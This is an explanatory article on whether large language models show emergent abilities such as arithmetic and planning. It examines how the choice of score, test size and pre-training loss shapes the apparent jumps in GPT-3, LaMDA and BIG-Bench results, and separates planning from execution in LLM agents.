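# Planning in LLM agents and the dispute over emergent abilities

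## What emergence, planning and agentic workflow mean

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Over the past several years, developers have made these models bigger and trained them on more data, and some abilities seemed to appear suddenly. Models failed a test almost completely up to a certain size, then passed it at some larger size. Researchers call these emergent abilities, and have claimed that they include arithmetic, following instructions and planning, which means deciding which steps to take, and in what order, to reach a goal. Planning matters more now that companies run models as agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a web search, reads the result and chooses its own next step.

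Since 2023, researchers have disputed whether sudden jumps in test scores come from changes in the models or from the tests themselves. They disagree partly because "emergent" has several meanings, and "planning" and "agent" are almost as ambiguous.

### What a model predicts and how researchers score it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of Portugal is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Lisbon". In pre-training, the long first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to give higher probabilities to the tokens that come next in the training text. The pre-training loss measures how far the predictions still are from the text. It is the average of −ln p over the text's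 tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The value of −ln p is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 4.6 when p is 0.01, and 0 when p is 1. The loss falls so regularly as developers add computing power that researchers fit equations called scaling laws to it. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such curves span more than seven orders of magnitude.

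Most tests of ability use a pass/fail score, which gives full credit if the answer matches the key exactly and none otherwise. Suppose that four models of increasing size assign probabilities of 1%, 10%, 30% and 60% to the correct answer to a question, and that the first three each assign a higher probability to a wrong answer. If each model gives its likeliest answer, the first three fail and the fourth passes. A continuous score, by contrast, changes with every small change in the probabilities. The Brier score, in its simplest form, is the squared difference between 1 and the probability assigned to the correct answer. The four models score 0.98, 0.81, 0.49 and 0.16, where lower is better.

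Wei and colleagues saw this difference in real data. They computed the loss on the correct answers for six tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests. The loss fell from one small model to the next even where the usual scores stayed close to chance. They added that this does not explain why those scores jump or let anyone predict the scale at which they will.

### Emergence with scale

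Most of the literature uses the definition from the same paper. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", so nobody can predict it simply by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They adapted the idea from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, reports more than 5,500 citations of their paper.

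"Larger" can refer to the amount of computation used in training, the number of parameters or the size of the training data, and these do not always increase together. DeepMind's Chinchilla model has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor, Gopher, but took a similar amount of computation to train. Wei and colleagues mostly plot scores against training computation. They also warn that the scale at which an ability first appears is not fixed, since a smaller model trained on better data might also have the ability.

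Read literally, the definition does not require a sudden change. An ability that improved gradually from nothing over ten model sizes would qualify. The idea of suddenness comes from Wei and colleagues' description of the performance curve, which stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above it. Later work has tended to treat suddenness as part of the definition. For example, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) interprets the definition as arguably making an abrupt improvement necessary but not sufficient.

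*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traces apparent jumps in ability to the researcher's choice of score. It separates two claims in the word "emergence": sharpness, meaning that the ability seems to go from absent to present all at once, and unpredictability, meaning that nobody could have said at what scale this would happen. Either can hold without the other, as shown by an invented curve for models A to F, where each model uses ten times the computation of the one before.

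```
score
 100% |
      |                                          F
  75% |                                  E
      |
  50% |
      |
  25% |
      |
   0% |  A       B       C       D
      +---------------------------------------------------
         1       10      100     1,000   10,000  100,000
                 training computation (model A = 1)
```

The score rises sharply, from zero at D to about three quarters at E. A researcher who had only models A to D could not have forecast this from their scores. But suppose that several earlier families of models had all begun to pass this test once their pre-training loss fell to the same value. Because loss is easy to extrapolate, the researcher could then have predicted, before anyone trained E, that E would pass. The rise would be just as sharp, but it would no longer be unpredictable.

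Suppose instead that the climb is gradual, with E scoring 15%, F scoring 30%, and four more tenfold increases in computation needed to reach 90%. Someone who knew only the scores of A to D would still have no basis for predicting that the climb would start at E rather than at a thousand times E's computation.

A real example of a failed prediction involves Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, did no better than chance with one worked example in the prompt. Its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested building a different kind of model of similar size. Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters, without the large architectural changes they had suggested.

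Both claims also depend on the researchers' circumstances. In *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, Rogers and Luccioni (2024) point out that model families often come in sizes such as 13, 70 and 150 billion parameters, and that the rise would likely look smooth if there were models in between. Jason Wei replied to such criticism in 2023 that the contrast in predictability is still interesting, because one can extrapolate performance on some problems from models 1,000 times smaller, but on others not even from models half the size. Rogers and Luccioni answer that the comparison is uneven. The thousandfold forecast comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, whose developers knew the target test in advance and worked to make scaling predictable, while nobody had prepared that way for the BIG-Bench tasks. If Rogers and Luccioni are right, the unpredictability depends partly on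 how much work goes into forecasting.

### Two other uses of the word

Researchers also call an ability emergent when nobody trained the model for it directly. A 2021 report cited by Rogers and Luccioni described few-shot learning in GPT-3, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, as emergent because its developers had neither trained for it nor expected it. This definition can apply to a single model, without comparing models of different sizes. But showing that an ability did not come from the training text requires knowing what the text contained, and companies often do not disclose this. Rogers and Luccioni argue that even for open models there is no method for tracing an output back to the evidence behind it. A weaker definition counts any ability the developers were unaware of. Under that definition, producing plausible chess moves would be emergent only because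 nobody had thought about how many chess games are on the Web. Rogers and Luccioni also found authors who use the word for properties that a model did learn from its pre-training data, which is nearly the opposite of the first meaning.

The oldest use of "emergence" comes from physics and philosophy, where it means a property of a whole that arises from the interaction of its parts and that none of the parts has. A tornado consists of dust and debris but behaves like neither. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, applies this to neural networks. Each artificial neuron does a simple sum, and the ability to recognise a cat is spread across the weights of the whole network, so no single neuron or layer has it. He thinks definitions that describe only outward behaviour miss this. Rogers and Luccioni accept that language models are emergent in this sense, but they say a small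 network that sorts film reviews into good and bad is too, so the label does little to distinguish language models.

An ability can be emergent in one sense of the word but not another. A small network that learned only from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello appears to have formed an internal picture of the board. This is emergent in the sense that nobody trained the network to do it, but it didn't come from scaling up a model. Conversely, a developer might train a large model on millions of worked plans and find that it can plan where a smaller one with the same training cannot. That ability would be emergent with scale, even though the developer had trained for it directly.

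### Why a jump in a score may not be enough

The third meaning of emergence is used in the study of complex systems. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), writing from the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for that field, argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that a jump in a test score, however sudden or surprising, is not by itself emergence.

Krakauer and colleagues also require a change inside the system that makes a shorter description of it possible. A physicist could describe a fluid by the position and momentum of every molecule, but fluid dynamics predicts the flow from a few bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. Krakauer and colleagues call such quantities coarse-grained and say that they "screen off" the details beneath them, because anyone who has the bulk quantities can predict what the system will do without the details. In a language model, the details are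 the weights and the activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a text. A claim of emergence therefore needs, at a minimum, a small set of internal variables that explain or predict the ability without reference to individual weights and activations.

They list five conditions, at least some of which typically hold where scientists speak of emergence:

- a new internal organisation that comes with adding more components and has a simple description;
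- a rapid or discontinuous change, as at a phase transition (water freezing, for instance), with the same result;
- compressed internal representations that the system itself uses;
- a new internal "alphabet" in which it encodes regularities;
- abilities from one task that carry over to different tasks.

Only one of the five involves a sudden change, and Krakauer and colleagues say outright that emergence does not require one.

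Their argument against relying on the jump is based on how language models get their abilities. In a gas or a crystal, complex structure comes from simple parts following simple rules, which they call "knowledge-out". A language model is a case of "knowledge-in" because training adjusts each parameter to fit a huge body of human text. A new ability may therefore just be something that training built piece by piece. They compare it to a computer program that does not work until the programmer writes the last control loop, when its performance leaps from zero to full without anything having emerged.

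In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) adopt this standard and conclude that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in Anderson's sense. They would ask whether a simple internal circuit tracks the ability, whether intervening on the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether knowing the circuit makes the weights unnecessary for predicting the behaviour. By their account, researchers have not tested most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue in this way. Krakauer and colleagues give even the Othello network only partial credit, because another study described its picture of the board as a large "bag of heuristics" and the evidence that the network uses the picture to choose moves was weak.

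This standard is demanding, and forecasters have a different question. A developer who needs to know whether the next model will manage a task that the present one fails can use scores and ignore the activations. But scores alone do not support the stronger claim that the larger model works in a new way.

### Planning, execution and latent planning

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) defines planning as deciding what steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. For an agent that books flights, the paper's example, a plan might be to check the times, baggage allowance and airline reviews for each flight in the search results, apply any discounts, and then choose by cost and travel time. To execute it, the agent has to look up one piece of information after another and combine each with what it has already found. Both planning and execution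 draw on knowledge, which the paper treats separately, such as what a baggage allowance is and how to add a baggage fee to a fare.

Suppose the agent books the wrong flight. If it never checked the baggage allowance, the plan was at fault. If it planned to check all twelve flights but misread the allowance for the ninth, the plan was fine and the execution failed. Both cases get a zero under pass/fail scoring. Sinha and colleagues think researchers have repeatedly mistaken failures of execution for an inability to reason or plan.

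In these examples the model writes down its plan before it acts, so an observer can read it. Many current models do this at length, in a "chain of thought" that precedes the answer. Latent planning happens in the model's activations, without a written plan. Suppose the booking agent looks up the traveller's frequent-flyer number before it searches for anything, without giving a reason. Six steps later, the number gets the traveller a discount. The transcript is consistent with the model having anticipated the discount, but also with it having learned from many similar transcripts that this lookup usually comes first.

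*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) distinguishes information about a future output that is merely present in a model's activations from information that the model uses. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) likewise counts an internal representation of the goal as planning only if it causes both the later output and the steps leading up to it.

### Agentic workflows and the origin of a plan

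Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, complains in a note recommending Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* that most people who say "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition. The guide states its definition explicitly, calling a system a workflow if code written in advance determines the order of the model calls and tool calls, and an agent if the model directs its own process. In prompt chaining, one kind of workflow, the first call, for example, writes an outline, a check confirms that the outline meets certain criteria, and another call writes the document. Some systems combine the two approaches. In Anthropic's orchestrator-workers pattern, a programmer fixes the overall arrangement, but one model call splits the task into parts and hands them to other calls. "Agentic workflow" is a convenient name for any system that links model calls and tools to do a task,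 whether a designer fixes the order of the steps, the model chooses it, or each does some of it.

Even the freest systems in this range consist of more than a model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a model plus a harness, the code that builds the prompts, calls the tools, tracks the state of the task and runs the loop. Changing the harness can change what a system achieves, even if the model stays the same. For example, when Anthropic built a coding agent, the model kept making mistakes with relative file paths after the agent changed directories. The engineers changed the tool to accept only absolute paths, and the mistakes stopped.

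A plan in such a system's log can therefore have three origins. Suppose the booking agent searches for flights, checks the baggage rules, compares prices and pays. A designer may have written that sequence into the code, leaving the model only to fill in each step. The prompt may have included an instruction to check baggage before price. Or the model may have worked out the sequence from a bare request to book a cheap flight for someone with two suitcases. The logs could be identical, but they reveal much about the model's ability to plan only in the last case. To tell which case it is, a researcher has to inspect the code and the prompt, remove the fixed sequence or the instruction, and run the task again. Setting a task that doesn't suit the usual order, such as a trip without luggage, also helps, because the researcher can see whether the agent still checks the baggage rules before comparing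 prices.

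## Arithmetic in the GPT-3 family: a jump that depends on the score

Arithmetic was one of the first abilities that researchers called emergent. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes, the largest with 175 billion parameters, and tested each on arithmetic problems with a few solved examples in the prompt. Berti and colleagues report that on three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and the largest got 80%.

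Wei and colleagues listed arithmetic first in their 2022 table of emergent abilities, using a BIG-Bench test that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose clearly above chance at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. For sums with four or five digits, Wei and colleagues placed the threshold for GPT-3 at 175 billion, though even that model was unreliable on them. *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reports that the 175-billion model scored 100% on two-digit addition, 80.4% on three-digit, 25.5% on four-digit and 9.3% on five-digit.

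Wei and colleagues already suspected that the scoring contributed to the jump. An exact-match score gives no credit for a nearly correct sum, so small improvements could build up without raising the score and then appear as a jump. They considered this an incomplete explanation at best, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an option.

### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

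In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues turned the suspicion into a mathematical model in which nothing about the language models changes suddenly. They start from the loss per token, and suppose that it falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is a negative one, so a larger N gives a smaller loss. This formula is only an illustration, and another smooth decline would work equally well.

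The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the model's probability for the correct token. So p equals e^(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1 as the loss falls towards 0.

Suppose the correct answer is L tokens long and an answer gets credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L.

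Schaeffer and colleagues compare this with token edit distance, the number of tokens that one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the model only ever substitutes wrong tokens for right ones, the expected distance is L(1 − p). This is a straight line in p, while p^L is a curve that stays near zero for a long time. For an answer of five tokens, the two scores look like this:

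| Probability of each token being right (p) | Loss per token (−ln p) | Exact match (p^5) | Token edit distance, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 86% | 0.15 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one wrong token on average, as does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. Exact match rises by 14 percentage points in the first case and by 42 in the second.

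Since −ln(p^L) is L times the loss, a five-token answer reaches a given exact-match score only when the loss is a fifth of what a one-token answer needs. If the loss halves each time the model becomes four times larger, that takes a model 25 times larger. On a chart with a logarithmic size axis, the five-token curve has the same shape as the one-token curve but lies further to the right. Under the power law, a longer answer therefore delays the rise without making it steeper, and a researcher whose models are all too small to reach the rise sees a flat line. By the same reasoning, even a one-token score would seem to rise abruptly from zero if the researcher included small enough models.

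This agrees with the order in Wei and colleagues' table, where GPT-3 manages three-digit sums at 13 billion parameters and longer ones only at 175 billion. It may also help explain why GPT-3 improved more evenly on some other tasks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that scores for recovering words from scrambled letters generally rose smoothly with model size. The model had to produce the exact word there too, but a token covers about 0.7 of a word on average, so most answers were probably only one or two tokens long, and p^L stays close to p. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

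Multiple-choice tests need a separate explanation, because the answer is a single choice. The usual score is 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, models this with a hidden score that grows continuously with the logarithm of scale. When the hidden score passes a threshold, the reported result goes from 0 to 1. This explains a jump on one question, but a test with a thousand questions averages over a thousand such steps. If the steps occur at very different model sizes, the average climbs gradually. For the whole test to jump, many steps must occur at about the same size, and the threshold alone does not explain why they would.

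### Tests too small to detect a low score

The measured score also depends on the number of test items. Schaeffer and colleagues define a test's resolution as the smallest success rate it can detect, which is about one divided by the number of items. If p is 0.3 and the answers are five tokens long, the model's true exact-match accuracy is 0.3^5, or 0.24%, about one sum in 410. On a test of 100 sums, the chance that it gets every one wrong and scores zero is (1 − 0.0024)^100, about 78%.

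A weaker model with p = 0.1 has a true accuracy of 0.001% and would almost certainly score zero as well. The two models would then look equally incapable, although the better one is three times as likely to get a token right. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer, the researcher would need about 1,230 sums for the better model and about 300,000 for the weaker one. With edit distance, 100 sums are plenty, because they contain 500 tokens and each counts separately.

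A flat line at zero therefore shows only that the smaller models succeed too rarely for the test to detect, so they may still have some of the ability.

### The GPT-3 experiments

Schaeffer and colleagues tested these ideas on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered through its API in March 2023, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The tasks were to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and to add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt.

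When scored by exact match, the models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved gradually from one model to the next. They then generated more test sums to measure accuracy more finely, and every model, including the smallest, got more right than expected by chance. As answers got longer, exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length, as the formulas predict.

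These results are good evidence that the small models scored zero partly because the test lacked the resolution to measure very low accuracy. They are weaker evidence that performance rises smoothly, because four models leave large gaps. The largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, and the 13-billion-parameter size, where Wei and colleagues had placed the jump on the BIG-Bench test, is missing. With such a gap, it is hard to tell a steady rise from a late jump under any score. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves list too few large models among the causes of apparent jumps.

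Berti and colleagues object instead to the chart that shows the small models above zero, because its logarithmic accuracy axis gives a rise from 1% to 10% as much room as one from 10% to 100%. As they read it, accuracy on the longer answers rises from below 10% in the models with roughly 1 to 10 billion parameters to nearly 100% in the largest, and they ask how that could not be a significant jump. They also find the edit-distance curves less regular than Schaeffer and colleagues suggest, and note that the claimed match between the curves and the mathematical model has no error bounds or statistical tests.

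Both readings of the chart can be right. The small models were making progress, which is visible on the logarithmic axis but hidden on the linear one. Most of the correct answers still arrived with the last model, as the linear axis shows. Schaeffer and colleagues go too far when they write in their caption that the claimed abilities "evaporate" with better statistics, because the statistics only rule out the idea that the ability was completely absent in the smaller models.

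They also did not use the three smaller models to forecast the fourth model's score before looking at it. They showed that a smooth curve is compatible with results they already had. This is evidence against sharpness, but weaker evidence against unpredictability.

### Which scores produce jumps in BIG-Bench

Other companies had not released their models for testing, so Schaeffer and colleagues analyzed published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that if the models caused the jumps, a model's performance on a task should jump under every reasonable scoring method, whereas jumps caused by the scoring should cluster under a few methods.

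To find candidates, they used an "emergence score" from the BIG-Bench project. The score divides the gap between a model family's best and worst results on a task by the typical change in results from one model size to the next. That change is the square root of the median squared difference between neighbouring models. The score is positive if the best model is larger than the worst one and negative otherwise. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence by this measure.

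Berti and colleagues report that the cut-off for emergence was a score above 100, which they consider too strict. Their example is four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, and their squares are 25, 100 and 4,900. The median square is 100 and its root is 10, so the emergence score is (90 − 5)/10 = 8.5, as they report. Few people would call that curve smooth. But Berti and colleagues suggest counting scores between 20 and 100 as emergent, and their own example would fail that test too, so the formula seems to be a bigger problem than the cut-off.

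The emergence score depends heavily on how many failing models the researchers happened to include, because a long flat stretch before the rise increases it. For GPT-3's three-digit addition, the three scores of 1%, 8% and 80% give an emergence score of 1.5, lower than the 2 that three models on a perfectly straight line would get. Adding three smaller models that each score 0% raises it to 80, and adding a fourth raises it to 113, even though the jump from 8% to 80% stays the same.

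Since this measure only suggests emergence, Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at cases that Jason Wei had identified by hand. These occurred under just 4 of the 39 metrics, and more than 92% of them under two, exact match and the multiple-choice score described above. But the 92% partly reflects how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics, so comparing metrics requires the share of results under each that jump. If 900 of 1,000 results used one of the two metrics, and 46 of those 900 and 4 of the other 100 jumped, the two metrics would account for 92% of the jumps, although the rates would be 5.1% and 4%.

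The count of 5 in 39 has a similar weakness. Several of the 39 metrics measure gender bias and presumably apply to few tasks, so there were few chances for a jump in ability to appear under them. But BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways, so the lack of jumps under other metrics is still some evidence for Schaeffer and colleagues' claim.

They also point out that anyone who looks through enough combinations of task, metric and model family will find some jumps by chance. They estimate that BIG-Bench has about a million combinations, based on at least 220 tasks, around 40 metrics per task and around 10 model families. Multiplying those figures gives about 88,000, which is still enough for some jumps to appear by chance.

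Rescoring the same outputs avoids the problem of how common each metric is. The researchers could do this for LaMDA because BIG-Bench had published its outputs. They took tasks on which the LaMDA family jumped under the multiple-choice score and recomputed the results with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. This is the most convincing part of the analysis, but it covers few tasks. Berti and colleagues count three, and add in a footnote that a task on Swahili proverbs had not looked emergent under the original score either.

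Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly with size. When they instead counted the reconstructions with an error below a fixed cut-off, the count rose suddenly with size for some cut-offs. They got a similar effect with networks that classify handwritten characters by giving credit only when the network classified every image in a group correctly. These experiments show that scoring can produce a jump where there was none, but not that it produced the jumps in language models.

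Schaeffer and colleagues weakened their claim between versions. In the April 2023 preprint, they wrote that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the version published at the NeurIPS conference that year, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and allowed that other abilities might genuinely appear abruptly. The evidence supports the later wording.

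### Easy digits, hard digits and tokens that are not digits

The formula p^L treats every token of every sum as equally difficult. Schaeffer and colleagues admit this is false but defend it as an approximation that gives curves of the right general shape. The approximation can err in two opposite directions.

One concerns differences between sums. Suppose a model gets every token right on half of all sums and every token wrong on the other half. Its average accuracy per token is 50%, so the formula predicts an exact-match score of 3% on five-token answers, but the true score is 50%. The average edit distance is 2.5 whether the errors are concentrated in this way or spread evenly. GPT-3's accuracy was uneven to some extent. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) notes that it did well on small numbers and on sums likely to be common in text, such as 12345678 + 87654321, and poorly on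 large numbers in general.

The other concerns differences in accuracy between digits. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) reports that when two later models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, multiplied numbers, they got the digits at the beginning and end of the product right more than 95% of the time. Accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10%, especially in products of longer numbers. If a model has 95% accuracy on four digits of a five-digit answer and 10% on the other, its average accuracy per digit is 78%, and the formula predicts 29% exact match. The true figure, assuming independence, is 0.95^4 × 0.1, or about 8%.

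This second case also shows that a continuous score can make a sudden improvement hard to see. Suppose a larger model learns to handle the middle digit, so that its accuracy on that digit rises from 10% to 95% while nothing else changes. Exact match rises from 8% to 77%, but edit distance falls by less than one token, from 1.1 to 0.25. If the improvement in that digit was sudden, it is easier to see in exact match. Both scores combine the digits, so a researcher can check whether it was sudden by plotting accuracy on each digit separately.

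GPT-3's results suggest that each digit is harder to get right in longer sums. The model scored 80.4% on three-digit addition. If its accuracy per digit had stayed the same, it would have scored roughly 75% on four-digit addition, where the answer is one digit longer, but it scored 25.5%. The additional carrying may have caused the rest of the drop, or perhaps the way the model processes numbers.

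GPT-3 reads numbers as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, not digit by digit, and *Language Model Behavior* notes that large numbers break up into tokens in unpredictable ways. A five-digit answer may be two or three tokens, so L in the formula is not always the number of digits. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) explains that in Llama 3 a number such as 147 is a single token. When the entire answer is one token, exact match is p, so compounding cannot explain a jump.

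*Modular Arithmetic* also suggests that the original thresholds had little to do with size alone. Llama 3's 8-billion-parameter model got 100% on a set of simple additions without instruction tuning or special training in arithmetic. It is smaller than the GPT-3 model at which Wei and colleagues saw arithmetic appear.

### Jumps under scores that give partial credit

Scoring may not explain every jump. Berti and colleagues say that jumps remain on four tasks even under a score that gives partial credit: arithmetic with modified rules, questions on the periodic table, translation from French to English, and transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), which means turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling.

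Partial credit does not always make a score smooth. BLEU, a common measure of translation quality, compares short runs of words in the model's output with those in a reference translation. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BLEU multiplies the match rates for runs of one, two, three and four words, so a translation with no matching run of four gets zero no matter how many individual words are right. This rule could cause a sudden rise in BLEU.

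The jump on the IPA task is harder to explain as an effect of the score. Jason Wei's reply to the critics, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, shows that even the loss on the correct answers has a large kink, which breaks the earlier trend. In Schaeffer and colleagues' model, the loss falls smoothly and the score creates the apparent jump, so the model cannot account for a kink in the loss itself. For modified arithmetic, by contrast, Wei finds the loss slightly smoother than exact match.

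Later experiments found other jumps that depend on a threshold in the training loss or on the random seed of the training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence.

### Whether a nearly correct sum is worth anything

Wei also objects in principle to partial credit for arithmetic. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. Wei sees little use in giving 37 more credit than −2.591 for being closer, and thinks any rule for doing so would be arbitrary.

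Token edit distance is an odd measure of arithmetic because it doesn't track the size of the error. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. If each digit is a token, a model that answers 2724 is only one edit away, though its answer is wrong by 7,000. A model that answers 9999 for 9999 + 1 is wrong by only 1, but needs five edits to reach 10000. A correct digit also need not come from correct working. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) describes models that confidently predicted that 592 × 392 begins with a 2, although they probably could not carry out the multiplication. A rough idea of the answer's size, or a memorised pattern, would be enough to get that digit right.

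This matters less for Schaeffer and colleagues' purpose, because they use edit distance to detect gradual change in the outputs, and a measure can do that without being a good way to grade arithmetic. Sanmi Koyejo, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine in *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that the idea is to ask how well the model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third. If small models get more digits right as they grow, something in them is improving before they get a whole answer right. But partial credit can't show whether they are getting better at addition or at guessing plausible digits.

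*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to near certainty over a short period. The post argues that many real tasks are like the hurdle, particularly chains of reasoning in which one wrong step ruins the rest. For someone who depends on the result, the sharp curve describes what the model can do. The same is true of a plan that fails if any step is wrong.

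This is a good argument for continuing to report pass/fail scores. It does not contradict the p^L calculation, because a jump can be important to users and still come from gradual improvement. The two sides disagree more substantially about whether anyone can use the gradual improvement to predict the jump.

A researcher who finds p = 0.5 and p = 0.7 in two small models, and has reason to expect 0.9 in the next, can in principle predict that exact match on five-token answers will rise from 17% to 59%. But the forecast is sensitive to small errors in p. If p turns out to be 0.85, the score is 44%, and if it is 0.95, the score is 77%. Longer answers make the forecast more sensitive. Over 50 tokens, raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the score from 36% to 61%. The blog post adds that people often don't know how to break a real task into simpler parts whose success they could track, at least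 until someone has solved it.

Wei replied that he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer and colleagues had not explained how to predict which metrics would show an abrupt improvement, or when. Li said the abilities were "still unpredictable" in that sense.

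A later paper with the same first author partly supports them for multiple-choice tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the score correlated with training computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the correct answer. When they divided the correct answer's probability by the total for all the options, as multiple-choice scoring does, the share dropped to 40%. Switching to the Brier score did little or nothing to restore the correlation, and switching to accuracy weakened it further.

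The probabilities of the wrong options cause this. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 1%, the only wrong option 0.5%, and the rest to words that are not options. The correct option has two thirds of the two options' combined probability, so the model chooses it. A larger model gives them 2% and 3%. Its loss is lower because it has doubled the probability of the correct option, but it now chooses wrongly, and its Brier score is worse too. To forecast the result, a researcher would have to know how the probabilities of both the correct and the wrong options change with scale. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues think it may be possible to find scaling laws for the wrong options.

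## Jumps that remain under continuous scores

Since 2024, several groups have found jumps that remain when researchers switch to a continuous score. Schaeffer and colleagues had argued that scoring creates the jumps, which implies that they should disappear under such a score. The new results are evidence about whether the changes are sharp, but not about whether anyone could have predicted them.

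### Loss on the horizontal axis

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against pre-training loss instead of model size or training computation. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them about once every 43 billion tokens. A small model late in its training can have the same loss as a large one early in its training. On twelve benchmarks, models with the same loss got about the same score, whatever their size. Another 28 models, with between 300 million and 6 billion parameters, fell on largely the same curves. When the researchers plotted scores against computation, the curves of the three main models separated on most benchmarks.

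Plotting scores against loss instead of size shows how well a model must predict text before it can do a task. Making a model larger is only one way to lower its loss. Meta trained its 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on more tokens and better-filtered text than OpenAI used for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. As a result, LLaMA beat GPT-3 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from mathematics to law, so a size threshold taken from GPT-3 would have been wrong for LLaMA.

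Scores on eight of the twelve benchmarks improved from the start as the loss fell. The exceptions were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the maths word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Every model did no better than guessing on these four until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

A threshold in loss also produces a threshold in size. Suppose that, for a fixed amount of training text, the loss cannot fall below 1.7, and the part above 1.7 halves with each tenfold increase in model size. If a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.7, one with 10 billion has 2.2 and one with 100 billion has 1.95. With a loss threshold of 2.2, scores would stay at chance up to 10 billion parameters and rise after that. With more training text, a smaller model could also reach 2.2.

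### Why 0.75 counts as guessing

Besides accuracy, Du and colleagues scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The first was the average probability that the model gave to the correct option, which is 0.25 for a model that guesses among four. The second was the full Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each of the four options and the ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A model that gives every option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 on every question.

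A model that knows nothing about the questions can have a Brier score worse than 0.75. If it is always certain that the answer is A, it scores 0 on the quarter of questions where A is right and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. It could halve that to 0.75 by learning to spread its probability evenly, without learning anything about any question. Du and colleagues saw the Brier score improve before the loss reached the threshold, but only towards 0.75. All three scores became better than guessing at about the same loss.

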